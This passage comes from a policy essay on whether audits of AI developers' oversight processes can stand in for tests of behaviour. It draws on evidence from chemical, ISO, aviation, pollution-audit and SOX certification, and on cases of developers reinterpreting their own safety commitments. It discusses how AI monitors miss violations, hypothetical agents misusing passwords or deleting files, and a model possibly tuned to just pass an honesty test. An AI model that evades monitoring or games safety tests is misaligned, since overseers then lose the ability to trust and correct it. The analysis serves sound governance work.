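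The rule took effect for large companies in January 2002, for small ones a year later and for very small ones a year after that, according to Food Safety Magazine's *Juice HACCP Approaches a Milestone*. Researchers could use those dates to check whether illness fell as each group came under the rule, but they couldn't separate the effect of planning from the effect of the microbe standard, because both applied to each company from the same day. The study is good evidence for a rule that combines oversight with a required result, whereas substitution would require only oversight.

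### Joining for cover

The American chemical industry launched a programme called Responsible Care in 1989, five years after a leak from a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Every member of the industry's main trade association had to adopt it. The programme had more than 100 management practices on subjects such as pollution, process safety and emergency planning. But each company set its own targets and graded its own progress, no outsider had to verify the grade, and in the programme's first decade the association expelled no company for falling short.

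Such a scheme appeals to companies that don't intend to do the work it requires. Lenox (2004), in *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities*, notes that the whole industry often suffers when self-regulation fails. A company therefore benefits from its competitors' efforts even if it makes none, and joining the scheme makes it harder for outsiders to distinguish the company from those competitors.

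In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, King and Lenox tested whether this happened, using data from 1987 to 1996 on 3,606 chemical plants belonging to about 1,500 firms. They weighted each plant's emissions by toxicity and compared the result with what a plant of its size and type would normally emit. Plants that emitted more than that got a positive score, and cleaner plants got a negative one.

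They found dirtier firms were more likely to be members in 1990. Members then improved 0.045 points a year more slowly than non-members, on a scale where firms' yearly changes had a standard deviation of about 0.4. The gap is small but statistically significant.

The gap is less certain when each firm is compared with itself over time. King and Lenox did this with a "fixed-effects" analysis, which removes every permanent difference between firms, including unmeasured ones. The estimate was still in the same direction but was no longer statistically significant. Only firms that joined or left during the period can inform such an estimate, and membership grew only from 130 to 160. The study therefore found no sign that Responsible Care made its members better, but it doesn't show that the programme made them worse.

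The industry's total toxicity-weighted emissions fell by nearly half over the ten years, and fell faster after the programme began. But after 1990, the annual rate of improvement rose by about 11 percentage points among non-members and about 2 points among members. Looking only at the total would therefore give a much more favourable view of the programme. When King and Lenox repeated the analysis plant by plant, improvement did speed up noticeably at members' plants, though still by less than at non-members' plants.

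They offer some innocent explanations. Members may have measured their emissions more carefully and so looked dirtier than they were. The programme may also have drawn attention to companies outside it and improved their conduct rather than its members'. And the programme was meant to prevent another Bhopal as well as to reduce emissions, but serious accidents are too rare to reveal much about any one firm.

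King and Lenox conclude that a scheme like this probably needs penalties imposed by informed outsiders. In *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, from the Tuck School of Business, King adds that the more successful programmes often use third parties to check compliance.

### Correcting for who joins

ISO 14001, an international standard for environmental management, normally involves an outside auditor. A factory has to review its effects on the environment, write and carry out a plan, assign responsibilities and correct problems, but it does not have to show that it breaks the law less often.

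*Green Clubs and Voluntary Governance*, by Potoski and Prakash, examined whether certified facilities complied better with air-pollution rules. It covered 3,709 American facilities subject to the Clean Air Act, of which 151 held a certificate by December 2001, and measured the share of months in 2000 and 2001 that each was out of compliance. Certified facilities were out of compliance 11.4 per cent of the time and the others 12.5 per cent, a difference of about four days a year.

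Their main estimate is much larger. After correcting for which facilities seek a certificate, they find that certification cut the time out of compliance by 7.7 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval about 1 to 14). Their model implies that, without certification, the certified facilities would have been out of compliance about 19 per cent of the time. This resembles the example in which careless developers seek certificates and certification brings them back to the average.

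Some evidence supports that picture. Facilities with middling compliance records were more likely to get certified than those with perfect or very poor ones, and frent inspections also made certification more likely. But the correction also has to account for unrecorded differences between facilities. For that, Potoski and Prakash need a variable that affects compliance only through certification. They use the amount a facility emits, arguing that American air rules mostly prescribe equipment and paperwork instead of quantities.

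That assumption is questionable, because a facility that emits more may well have more equipment that can break down and more inspectors watching it. Potoski and Prakash report that their result holds without the assumption, but the correction then depends on the unrecorded differences following a bell curve. Either way, the estimated effect is seven times the gap in the raw figures, so most of it comes from the statistical model.

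Potoski and Prakash also count a facility certified in late 2001 as certified for the whole two years, so some of the good conduct came before the certificate. The officials who decide whether a facility complies may also think well of ISO 14001. One they interviewed called it the "gold standard" of its kind. If a certificate makes officials more lenient, a facility's record can improve without its conduct changing, although the study has no evidence that this happened.

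Prakash and Potoski say their study has the usual faults of an observational one, and they don't claim that ISO 14001 could replace regulation or would work if regulation were weaker. In a later book, *The Voluntary Environmentalists*, they again find that ISO 14001 members on average pollute less and comply better. They suspect outside audits explain why ISO 14001 did better than Responsible Care. That is plausible, but one study measured legal compliance and the other measured emissions, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the audits.

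Researchers can also correct for selection by matching each certified company with a similar uncertified one. *Quality Management and Job Quality* (Levine and Toffel, 2010) did this for ISO 9001, the quality management standard. It paired 471 Californian employers that adopted the standard with 471 that did not, using records of injuries, payroll, staff numbers, wages, sales and job risk. The study found that injury rates fell slightly at the adopters, but the total cost of injuries did not.

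ISO 9001 is meant to make products consistent, so its small effect on injuries doesn't mean it has failed. But that small effect is a reason to be cautious about treating a general management certificate as evidence of safety.

Matching works only for differences that somebody recorded. In the years before adoption, injury costs rose by roughly 25 per cent at the adopters and fell by about 4 per cent at their matches. A company that seeks a certificate after a bad spell will probably have fewer injuries later whatever it does, because bad spells tend to end. But Levine and Toffel made 21 comparisons of this kind, and about one of them would look this uneven by chance alone.

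Another of Levine and Toffel's results shows more clearly how much selection can remain after matching. Adopters went out of business at about a twentieth of the rate of their matches, which a quality manual can hardly explain. Obvious financial trouble doesn't explain it either, since the two groups had similar credit ratings and payment records. Perhaps owners who expect to close or sell their company don't bother to get it certified, and no database records those expectations.

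### Certificates without the work

These studies treat all certified companies alike, but some follow the standard every day and others only when an audit is due. *Decoupling of Standard Implementation from Certification* (Aravind and Christmann, 2011) examined both whether facilities were certified to ISO 14001 and how well they implemented it. On average, certified facilities did not have significantly better environmental performance than uncertified ones, but performance did depend on how well a facility implemented the standard. According to Ferron Vilchez's (2016) summary of the finding, facilities that put little time or money into maintaining and updating their systems did no better than those that had never adopted the standard.

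This is a measured case of symbol-substance decoupling, which Cihon and colleagues feared would happen with AI certificates. The average benefit of a certificate then combines the results of companies that follow the standard properly and companies that don't. Suppose that following a standard properly cuts incidents by 40 per cent, but only half of the certified companies do so and the rest don't improve. Certified companies then have 20 per cent fewer incidents on average, but a customer can't tell which half a particular company is in.

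When a study finds that certificates make no difference, oversight may still have worked where companies practised it. A supporter of certifying oversight instead of behaviour could fairly blame the disappointing results on auditors who tested too little. An honest assessor who planted violations and sampled records might have told the serious companies from the others, but no study here tests a certificate of that kind. *Decoupling of Standard Implementation from Certification* also leaves some doubt about cause, because a well-run facility may both follow the standard properly and pollute less for other reasons.

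*Substantive versus Symbolic Implementation of ISO 14001*, a study of Greek firms, argues that how much outside pressure a firm faces influences whether it makes the standard part of its daily work, though more pressure may not always mean more effort.

The research designs differ in which explanations they can exclude:

| Design | Example | What it can rule out | What can still mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
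| Compare certified with uncertified | Raw averages in Potoski and Prakash | Very little | Selection in either direction |
| Match similar companies | Levine and Toffel | Differences in the records | Plans and attitudes that nobody recorded |
| Model who joins | Main estimate in Potoski and Prakash | Unrecorded differences, if the assumptions hold | A wrong assumption |
| Compare each firm with itself before and after joining | Fixed-effects analysis in King and Lenox | Permanent differences between firms | Few firms that join; other changes at the same time |
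| Compare places or products with and without a law | Bennear; Minor and Parrett | Companies' choice to join | Differing trends; other rules that arrive together |
| Assign oversight at random | None of these studies | Selection of every kind | Small samples; effects outside the experiment |

The most encouraging results come from the studies of compulsory planning, which best rule out the effect of companies' own choices. This gives some support to the strong version of the premise. The weak version has less support, because the raw gap for ISO 14001 was only four days a year and membership in Responsible Care was associated with worse conduct.

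### The dispute over aircraft software

Software engineers have argued for decades about whether a good development process is evidence of a good product. Much of the argument concerns DO-178, the standard that aviation regulators accept for the software in airliners. It sorts software into levels by how bad a failure would be. The current version, DO-178C, sets 71 objectives for level A, where a failure could destroy the aircraft, and 26 for level D, where a failure would be a minor problem. The objectives include tracing each requirement to the code that implements it and to a test of that code. At higher levels, somebody other than the author must check much of the work.

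No one can run enough tests to show that software will fail less than once in a billion hours, so regulators also rely on the process used to develop it. But nobody has measured how much meeting more process objectives reduces the failure rate. An engineer can show that a program met all 71 objectives but can't say whether that makes it ten times as reliable as one that met 26, twice as reliable, or no more reliable.

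*Software for Dependable Systems* (2007), a report by a US National Academies committee led by the computer scientist Daniel Jackson, concluded that following a prescribed process is not enough. The committee said a developer should state exactly which properties the system has, such as "the pump never delivers more than the set dose", and present evidence and an argument for each that an outsider can examine. It still wanted a rigorous process, because without one nobody can trust that the program in use is the one the engineers analysed. It also complained that there was too little data on software failures to tell which methods work.

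In 2003, Andy German of the British defence company QinetiQ reported one of the few direct comparisons, a close analysis of aircraft code that had already been through certification. The analysts found faults about as often in level A code as in level B code. The two levels have almost the same objectives, so this is weaker evidence against the standard than it seems. A comparison of levels A and D would be more informative.

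Defenders of DO-178 point to its record. Dewi Daniels, who worked on the current version, wrote in 2011 that investigators had not blamed a software failure for the loss of any airliner in passenger service. John Rushby of the research institute SRI International agreed that the approach seemed to work, but thought nobody could say quite why. The standard's objectives may catch the dangerous errors, or the benefit may come from experienced engineers, cautious designs, backup systems and the habit of investigating every incident.

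This defence relies on observed behaviour. People trust the process because airliners have flown for decades with software developed under it, and investigators have examined the crashes. But by the 3/*n* rule, even a billion flight hours without a software disaster would only support an upper bound of three disasters per billion hours, which is above the usual target of one. The record also has no comparison group, because no airline flies passengers on software developed without the process.

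DO-178 also mainly checks that software meets its requirements. It can't make a program safe if the requirements themselves are dangerous, as the crashes of two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft showed. This is a larger problem for AI, because nobody writes a full set of requirements for a language model and traces each one to particular numbers inside it. An AI developer that adopted the standard's paperwork would have only part of the process, and would lack the flight record that makes people trust the standard.

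### What a study of AI developers would need

As of early December 2026, there appears to be no published study linking AI developers' governance scores or ISO/IEC 42001 certificates to incidents or test results. The second premise therefore rests on analogy with factories, food and aircraft.

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on risks from AI, grades leading developers on governance, among other things, in its AI Safety Index. The overall grade includes some safety test results, so a researcher comparing governance with test results would need to use the governance marks alone. Otherwise, they would partly be comparing the tests with themselves. The graders should also not know the companies' incident records, because a recent scandal may lead them to mark down a company's governance.

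Incident counts are hard to compare because a developer with a good monitor discovers more of its own violations. Careful measurement may have made the members of Responsible Care look dirty in the same way. Suppose one developer's agents commit 100 violations and its monitor catches 90 per cent of them, while another's agents commit 300 and its monitor catches 20 per cent. The first developer would report 90 incidents and the second 60, even though the second had three times as many violations. A study that used the reported numbers would find that better oversight goes with worse conduct.

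The researchers would therefore need a count of violations that doesn't depend on each developer's own monitor. An outside team could read random samples of agent logs from every developer, using one definition of a violation. The researchers would also need to know how many tasks the agents carried out, because a company with ten times as many users may have more incidents even if its agents are safer. They would need dates to see whether conduct changed after certification. They would also need the scope of each certificate, because an incident in a research laboratory that the certificate doesn't cover isn't evidence about the certified part of the company.

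Even with perfect data, a study would have very few frontier developers to compare. Ball and Ramakrishnan's proposed trigger would cover perhaps five to ten American firms. With eight developers, the correlation between governance and conduct must exceed about 0.7 to be statistically significant by the usual test, so the study would probably miss even a large effect of oversight.

The new laws won't provide much evidence, although compulsory planning produced the best evidence in other industries. Bennear could compare states with and without planning laws because each factory is in only one state. A frontier developer sells the same model everywhere, so a California law changes how the whole company works and leaves no unaffected part for comparison. Researchers also can't learn much by comparing companies just above and just below California's $500 million revenue threshold, because there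 may be only one or two of each.

Many more companies use AI than build frontier models, so a study of AI users with ISO/IEC 42001 certificates could have a sample as large as the one for ISO 14001. It might show, for example, whether certified banks make fewer unfair lending decisions. That would be useful to bank customers, but it would be weak evidence of whether a laboratory can control its most capable agents.

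A developer could get much better evidence by experimenting on itself. It could randomly assign agent tasks to its usual monitor or a stricter one, and have reviewers who don't know which monitor was used check every task for harm. If the usual monitor lets harm through in 1 per cent of tasks and the stricter one in 0.5 per cent, about 4,700 tasks in each group would give an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. That is a small experiment for a company whose agents carry out thousands of tasks a day. The developer would learn whether a particular monitor reduces harm on ordinary tasks, but not whether a board committee or a whistleblowing policy does, because it can't randomly assign those to some tasks and not others.

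King and Lenox remark that they could do their research only because the chemical industry was among the most measured in a country with elaborate rules on public reporting. The argument for substitution starts from the premise that outsiders can't observe AI developers' conduct well enough to certify it. But testing its second premise, that better oversight goes with better conduct, also requires good observations of conduct, at least for a sample of developers and for a time.

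## Whether the assessor will tell the truth

A customer who doubts a product test can often get somebody else to run another. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes a test of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite model that Brundage's non-profit, AVERI, reported on in August 2026. The model and AVERI's unpublished questions went encrypted into a sealed part of Google's computers, which ran only code that the parties had approved. Google didn't see the questions, and AVERI graded the answers without seeing the model's weights. Singapore's AI Safety Institute ran a separate evaluation with its own private questions.

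A second assessor would find it harder to check a report on oversight than a report on a model's behaviour. If the first assessor reports that engineers answered every alert within fifteen minutes between January and June, the second can't watch them do it. She needs the company's permission to read its records, and by then the company may have replaced the monitor. Hadfield (2026), in *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance*, points out that researchers can buy a car or a medical device and take it apart, but can't reproduce the largest AI models in their own laboratories. Outsiders know even less about staff rotas and alert logs than about the models, because customers can at least put questions to a public model.

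Bad oversight may also do no visible damage for years. A monitor that never catches one type of violation causes no trouble until an agent commits that violation, so customers rarely find out which assessors were careless. Fortune (2026) reported a complaint that outsiders cannot independently distinguish frontier companies with excellent safety practices from those with mediocre ones.

### When the company picks its assessor

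Companies usually choose and pay the people who certify them. An assessor who writes a harsh report may lose the client, and perhaps other clients who hear about it. Doing the work properly also costs money.

Let *F* be the future profit an assessor would lose by reporting bad news, and *k* the money it saves by skimping on the work. Let *q* be the chance that somebody exposes a false report, and *L* what the assessor then loses in fines, lawsuits and business. An assessor who cares only about money does the work and reports honestly if

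*q* × *L* > *F* + *k*

Suppose an assessor expects $2 million in future profit from a developer's business, would save $200,000 by auditing carelessly, and would lose $10 million if exposed. Honesty is then more profitable only if the chance of exposure is above 22 per cent. That chance might be realistic for a product test that rivals can repeat, but it seems high for a report on last spring's alerts. Many assessors have scruples, but a company free to choose its assessor can look for one with fewer.

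### The Gujarat experiment

The best evidence on this conflict comes from a two-year field experiment that Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues ran with the pollution regulator in the Indian state of Gujarat, reported in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013). Since 1996 Gujarat had required its more polluting industrial plants to hire private auditors, who visited three times a year, measured pollution and reported to the regulator. The rules already included safeguards. Audit teams had to be recertified every two years, no audit firm could serve a plant for more than three years in a row, and an auditor caught filing a false report could be struck off. But plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees on average for an audit, while a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost roughly 40,000, so some auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements.

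The experiment covered 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. For about half of them, chosen at random, the researchers changed the auditors' incentives:

- They assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept it.
- A central pool paid the auditor a fixed 45,000 rupees, whatever the report contained.
- Staff from engineering colleges, which never competed for these audits, made unannounced visits to re-measure a random fifth of the readings. These *back-checks* covered the same pollutants at the same spots, usually within a couple of weeks.
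- In the second year, pay depended on how well an auditor's readings matched the back-checks. The most accurate half got 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

The researchers also back-checked some plants under the old rules, without warning the auditors, to see how truthful their reports were. Auditors reported that 7 per cent of plants exceeded the legal limit for soot and dust from boiler chimneys, but the back-checks found that 59 per cent did. Nearly three quarters of the auditors' readings fell just under the limit, where an invented number would attract little attention. Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported about 29 per cent of readings as legal.

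Under the new rules, false reports of compliance fell by about 80 per cent. Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at once, and these firms reported more pollution at the plants where the new rules applied, so the fall can't be put down to better auditors. But some cheating continued. Auditors still put 39 per cent of their soot and dust readings just under the limit, compared with 14 per cent in the back-checks.

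About six months after the last audits, a separate survey found that average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the new rules than at plants under the old ones. Most of the reduction was in water pollution and at the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed. Duflo and colleagues think the penalties explain this pattern. The regulator threatened closure or cut off the power in more than 70 per cent of its actions against plants at over ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10 per cent of those against plants slightly above it. An honest report was therefore likely to bring a severe penalty only for the worst polluters. The size of the effect also depends on a few very dirty plants under the old rules. Capping the most extreme 1 per cent of readings reduces it to 0.11 standard deviations.

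The experiment tested all the changes as a package, so it can't show which one mattered most. Reported pollution jumped at the start of the second year, when accuracy pay began, which suggests that the bonus had an effect of its own. Tentative evidence also suggests that auditors became more careful at plants under the old rules once they had experienced a back-check there. The experiment lasted only two years, and Duflo and colleagues warn that back-checkers might eventually collude with auditors. They put the cost at about $1,300 per plant and the benefit at $7,300, but call those figures far from definitive.

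The Gujarat auditors measured pollution, which is an outcome, and the colleges could measure it again by the same method. A certificate on oversight needs a measurement that is just as repeatable, and tests with planted violations come closest. Suppose an assessor reports that a developer's monitor catches 95 per cent of planted violations, but when a second team plants 20 similar ones, the monitor misses four or more. If the reported rate were right, that would happen less than 2 per cent of the time, so the regulator would have good grounds to question the first assessor. The second team would have to arrive soon after the first, before engineers changed the monitor. An assessor's opinion that the head of safety has enough authority would be much harder to back-check.

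### Control weaknesses that went unreported

Financial reporting in the United States provides evidence on whether companies and their auditors disclose weak processes. Section 404 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 requires public companies to report on their internal controls, and auditors must check many of those reports. *How Effective is Internal Control Reporting under SOX 404?* (Rice and Weber, 2011) covers companies that later corrected their published accounts and were found to have had weak controls when they made the errors. Only 32.4 per cent had reported a serious weakness at the time. The others, along with their auditors, had reported that the controls were effective. The share that reported a weakness also declined over the years, so a fall in reported weaknesses may not mean that controls improved.

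Some of the failures were probably honest oversights, but incentives seem to have mattered too. Companies were less likely to report a weakness if they needed to raise money, or if they paid their auditor larger fees for other services. Disclosure was more common when the auditor put in more effort or the company had recently changed auditors. *Why did management and auditors fail to identify ineffective internal controls* found a similar link with fees when it compared 56 companies that had to amend their first report on controls with 344 that had admitted serious weaknesses from the start. The companies that amended their reports spent a larger share of their auditor fees on non-audit work.

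Rice and Weber's sample contains only companies whose accounts proved wrong. A company whose auditor spotted a weakness early may have fixed it and never had to correct its accounts, so auditors in general probably do better than one in three. Still, a customer relies on a certificate most when something is about to go wrong, and in those cases most reports were reassuring.

Honesty could even make things worse for a company. *Does SOX 404 Have Teeth?* (Rice, Weber and Wu, 2015) examines what happened to companies after they corrected their accounts. The results suggest that managers who had disclosed a weakness found it harder to claim later that they hadn't known about it. Rice, Weber and Wu doubt that lawsuits and regulators gave companies much reason to be candid. According to the American Accounting Association, 525 of the 659 companies in the study had reported no serious weakness beforehand.

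A dispute in 2026 concerned whether anyone had done the checks at all. An anonymous writer accused Delve, an American start-up that helps companies obtain SOC 2 reports, of supplying fake evidence of compliance. According to IANS Research's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026), the allegations include audit conclusions written before the observation period had ended, and controls marked effective without evidence that anyone had tested them. Delve denies the claims, saying that independent auditors issue the reports and that the supposedly pre-filled evidence consisted of standard templates. Hindustan Times' *Indian-origin founder breaks silence on allegations against startup Delve* reports that the start-up investor Y Combinator parted ways with the company. Delve's founders blamed a malicious actor who they said had stolen and misrepresented its data, but admitted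 that they "grew too fast" and offered customers free repeat audits.

The customers' certificates couldn't show who is right. Inc.'s *The Delve Scandal* reports that Delve attributed the similarity of its clients' reports to industry templates. If genuine reports are that similar, a reader can't tell a careful audit from an invented one by reading the report.

### Licensed competitors or insurers

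Several proposals for AI would rely on private assessors supervised by the government. In Hadfield's version, called *regulatory markets*, governments license private regulators and hold them responsible for safety. Developers must buy oversight from one of these regulators, and the regulators compete to find better methods.

*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes a voluntary version. A developer that opts in lets a private body check whether it meets a heightened standard of care, and in return gets protection from lawsuits over harm its customers cause by misusing its models. Ball wants several such bodies, competing on cost, technical standards and ways of checking compliance, because nobody yet knows which approach works best. He recognises that they might also compete by becoming more lenient, and includes safeguards against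 this.

Fathom, which promotes IVOs, explains in *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* that it wants government to set the safety outcomes and licensed experts to verify them. In the Washington Examiner's *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, Fathom's representative called this "an independent crash test" of products, as opposed to an audit of whether a laboratory had kept its word. This is a good answer to part of the problem, because another laboratory can repeat a crash test, but it is a defence of certifying behaviour rather than oversight processes. Under the July FRONTIER Act, IVOs would also judge a developer's governance and monitoring, and those findings would be harder to repeat.

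Gabriel Weil, a law professor and a fellow of the Institute for Law & AI, objects that developers would typically choose and pay their IVOs. In *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* (2026), he compares IVOs to the credit-rating agencies that competed for the business of banks selling risky securities before the 2008 financial crisis. Supporters reply that government can revoke the licence of a lenient IVO. Weil thinks this reply undermines their case. They want private verifiers because government lacks expertise, but government would need that expertise to recognise a bad verifier.

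Supporters of private verification often cite Underwriters Laboratories, whose safety mark appears on billions of products. Weil draws a different lesson from its history. The company began in 1894 with the backing of fire insurers, who lost money when electrical equipment burned down buildings. Manufacturers now pay for the tests, but the people who buy a toaster are usually the people it might hurt, so they want the mark to be reliable. A rogue AI agent may attack a company that never bought anything from its developer, so the developer's customers have less reason to care whether its certification is reliable.

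Weil would require frontier developers to carry liability insurance and have the insurer assess their safety. An insurer would lose money on claims if it underestimated the risk, and lose customers to rivals if it overestimated it. Each policy would cover the whole company for a year, but a major new training run or a decision to publish a model's weights would trigger a reassessment. The government would set the minimum cover and check that insurers could pay, but would not have to judge which models were safe.

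### Reasons to report bad news

Assignment by a regulator directly reduces *F*, the business an assessor loses by being harsh, because the developer can't dismiss its assessor over a bad report. But assignment gives the assessor no reason to work hard, and the developer may still be able to reward leniency with consulting contracts or a well-paid job. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to disclose financial relationships and to observe cooling-off periods when people move between audit and industry. Assignment also requires enough assessors to choose from. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the experiment's first year, while only a few organisations can assess a frontier developer. Duflo and colleagues suggest that assignments might last longer than a year in industries where clients' systems are complicated and take time to learn.

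Pooled fees stop a developer from paying more for a kinder report. They could also free small assessors from the direct financial dependence on AI companies described in Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI*. Cost isn't a serious obstacle. If ten developers each needed an annual audit costing $1 million, a levy on them would have to raise $10 million a year. Brundage and colleagues call for urgent work on alternatives to payment by the audited company. However, a fixed fee alone doesn't stop an assessor from taking the money and skipping the tests. Duflo and colleagues doubt that higher pay without monitoring would have changed much in Gujarat.

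Re-inspection raises *q*, the chance of exposure, and gives the assessor a reason to do the work as well as to report it honestly. It works best when the result has consequences for the assessor, as it did with the second-year bonus. The reward should be for accuracy, because an assessor paid for every fault would have a reason to invent some. Re-inspection also partly answers Weil's objection about expertise. A regulator needs less skill to compare two independent sets of results than to judge every assessment itself, although it still has to find a competent second team that doesn't depend on the same clients.

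Losing a licence can be a very large penalty, but the threat is weak when exposure is unlikely. If an assessor stands to lose $10 million and has a 2 per cent chance of exposure, the expected penalty is only $200,000. Gujarat could already strike off dishonest auditors when nearly three in ten readings were falsely reported as compliant. A government with only three licensed AI assessors might also hesitate to close one. Brundage and colleagues propose an "auditor of auditors", modelled on the PCAOB, that could revoke accreditation. But the PCAOB was already supervising American auditors in the years when most of the companies Rice and Weber studied reported that their weak controls were effective. An auditor of auditors for AI would probably need to repeat some assessments itself instead of mainly reviewing paperwork.

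Insurers still have money at stake after they sign a policy, so they have a reason to keep looking for problems. The Institute for Law & AI points to car insurers, which offer safety training and devices that record how people drive. But an insurer has no natural reason to tell the public what it finds. It may raise the premium or privately ask for fixes instead. Weil's proposal would require insurers to disclose their risk assessments and make them liable for false ones.

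Experience with cyber insurance suggests that insurers don't always check what companies tell them. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* finds that the market took about 20 years to mature without developing a way to verify customers' security, so insurers priced the risk more than they reduced it. In AI, insurers often can't see whether the controls a company describes exist, so they might need a trustworthy assessor themselves before they could act as one. Some would prefer to avoid the risk. Tech Policy Press' *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions* cites a Financial Times report that AIG and other insurers had asked American regulators for permission to limit their liability for mistakes by AI agents and chatbots.

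### Pricing a catastrophe that has never happened

Weil notes that insurers have often covered new risks without a record of past losses, such as satellite launches and, from 1957, nuclear reactors. They can charge more when they are uncertain, which would reward developers for letting assessors see more. That seems reasonable for harms such as data theft or a damaging software failure, because claims would soon expose an insurer that had set its prices too low.

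Catastrophes are too rare to provide such correction, just as they would seldom expose a bad IVO. If ten developers each have an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of causing one in any year, the probability of five years without one is 95 per cent. If the annual chance is 1 in 10,000, it is 99.5 per cent. Five years without a catastrophe would barely help an insurer tell the two risks apart. An insurer that charged a tenth of the right price would most likely make a profit and take customers from its more careful rivals.

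The amount of cover also limits how much an insurer cares. Say a developer has $10 billion of cover and a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of causing $1 trillion in damage. The expected damage is $1 billion a year, but the insurer expects to pay only

0.001 × $10 billion = $10 million

If the developer halves the risk, society saves an expected $500 million a year and the insurer saves $5 million. A precaution that did this for $50 million a year would be well worth it for the public, but a premium discount based on the insurer's own savings would not cover its cost.

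Weil accepts that premiums are unlikely to reflect extreme risks, and wants public oversight to cover them. He also argues that precautions against insurable losses, such as better containment and closer monitoring of agents, largely reduce catastrophic risk as well. But the two kinds of precaution overlap only partly, since an insurer worried about routine claims would have little reason to pay for a safeguard against a new biological weapon.

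Other schemes try to make more money available to cover the largest risks. Weil suggests making every frontier developer pay a share of the damages if one of them causes a catastrophe, as American nuclear operators must after a reactor accident. Oxford Law Blogs (2025) argues that this would give developers a reason to monitor one another, perhaps through a jointly owned insurer like those that many large American law firms use. Rivals have the expertise to recognise a weak monitoring system, but developers would have to let competitors examine their most sensitive work.

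AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* proposes catastrophe bonds. Investors put up money in advance, receive regular payments from the developer, and lose their money if a defined disaster occurs. This means the money is already set aside when it's needed, though investors would have to guess the odds, as insurers do. Trout (2024) proposes that government cover the largest losses and charge developers a fee based on their risk. A government can pay far more than an insurer, but Trout acknowledges that even governments couldn't pay for an existential catastrophe. Somebody would still have to assess each developer's risk honestly to set the fee.

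Weil's most promising idea for extreme risks is to punish near misses. If a developer's carelessness nearly caused a catastrophe, a court could award damages large enough to reflect the disaster that almost happened. Insurers could learn from these cases and would have a reason to prevent them. But large penalties would give developers a strong reason to hide near misses, and insurers would depend on someone inside the company to report them.

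## Whether oversight binds the developer that owns it

Even an honest assessor can report only on the rules a developer has now. The developer wrote those rules, pays the people who enforce them and can usually change both. The argument for substitution therefore also needs its fourth premise, that the oversight process keeps binding the developer when compliance is against the developer's interests.

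Suppose the developer of the software-writing agent has promised to hold back any model that uses somebody else's password in more than one test in 1,000. A new model does so in one test in 200, and a large customer is waiting for it. The developer could break the rule and release the model anyway. It could also raise the limit to one in 100 and release the model in compliance. Or the model might pass the password test but do damage another way, such as by deleting files it has permission to open. The developer would then be complying with a rule that doesn't cover the danger. Auditors checking compliance would find a violation only in the first of these three cases.

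### OpenAI, Google and xAI

In August 2026 Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group that wants federal regulation of frontier AI, claimed in *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* that each of the three leading developers had "walked back or worked around its own safety commitments" over two years. The group did not list instances. Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, written for the Midas Project, a watchdog group that tracks changes to developers' safety policies, describes at least one for each company.

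OpenAI released the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026 and rated its cybersecurity capability "High", a first for the company. Gallagher argues that this rating should have triggered safeguards against misalignment, where a model pursues aims its developer didn't intend. OpenAI acknowledged in its safety report that its measures might not appear to meet the standard in its framework, but said the wording was ambiguous and that it had meant those safeguards only for models that can also work autonomously over long periods. Two outside critics, Steven Adler and Zvi Mowshowitz, thought the wording was clear. OpenAI's reading is awkward even if it is sincere, because the company also says it has no robust way to measure that kind of autonomy, so the safeguards may never be triggered.

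Outsiders can't check whether Google followed its framework, which promises new evaluations when an update brings "a material increase in performance". On 12 February 2026 Google released an update to Deep Think, a reasoning mode of Gemini 3, that scored 84.6 per cent on a test of abstract puzzles where Gemini 3 Pro had scored 31.1 per cent. A spokesperson told the Midas Project that Deep Think ran on the older model, so the existing evaluations applied, and later added that Google had carried out further evaluations before launch. A week later Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own safety documentation, which led Gallagher to suspect that Deep Think had been running on a new model. The accusation is plausible but unproven, though an auditor with access to Google's records could probably settle it quickly.

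The clearest breach was by xAI, which is not one of ARI's three companies. In August 2025 it published a rule against deploying any model that lies more than half the time on an honesty test called MASK. One week later it released Grok Code Fast 1, which had lied 71.9 per cent of the time. xAI justified the release by saying that the limit didn't apply to a model designed for coding. Its later Grok 4.1 Thinking scored 49 per cent. That may be a coincidence, but a company that adjusts a model until it passes would also be likely to get a score just inside the limit.

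In all three cases, the company had an interpretation of the rule under which it had done nothing wrong. A compliance audit would catch such cases only if the auditor, not the developer, decided what the rule meant.

### Anthropic's pledge to pause

Anthropic's changes are the easiest to check because the company publishes a log of them. The first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, required stronger safeguards for models with more dangerous abilities. A year later, the company reviewed its own compliance and admitted several shortfalls (Anthropic, 2026). It had finished one round of evaluations three days late, and some evaluations had left out basic techniques for eliciting a model's full ability. Anthropic judged that the risk was minimal, and extended the interval between evaluations from three months to six so that its teams wouldn't rush. This was a sensible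 response to a trivial delay, but it also meant that the company loosened its own deadline after missing it.

In May 2025 Anthropic changed a footnote to its standard for protecting model weights. The standard had already excluded highly sophisticated insiders working under a state's influence from the threats it covered, and the new text excluded sophisticated insiders in general. Anthropic called this a minor revision. Eight days later it released Claude Opus 4, its first model under that standard. An auditor would then have checked the model's security against the narrower version.

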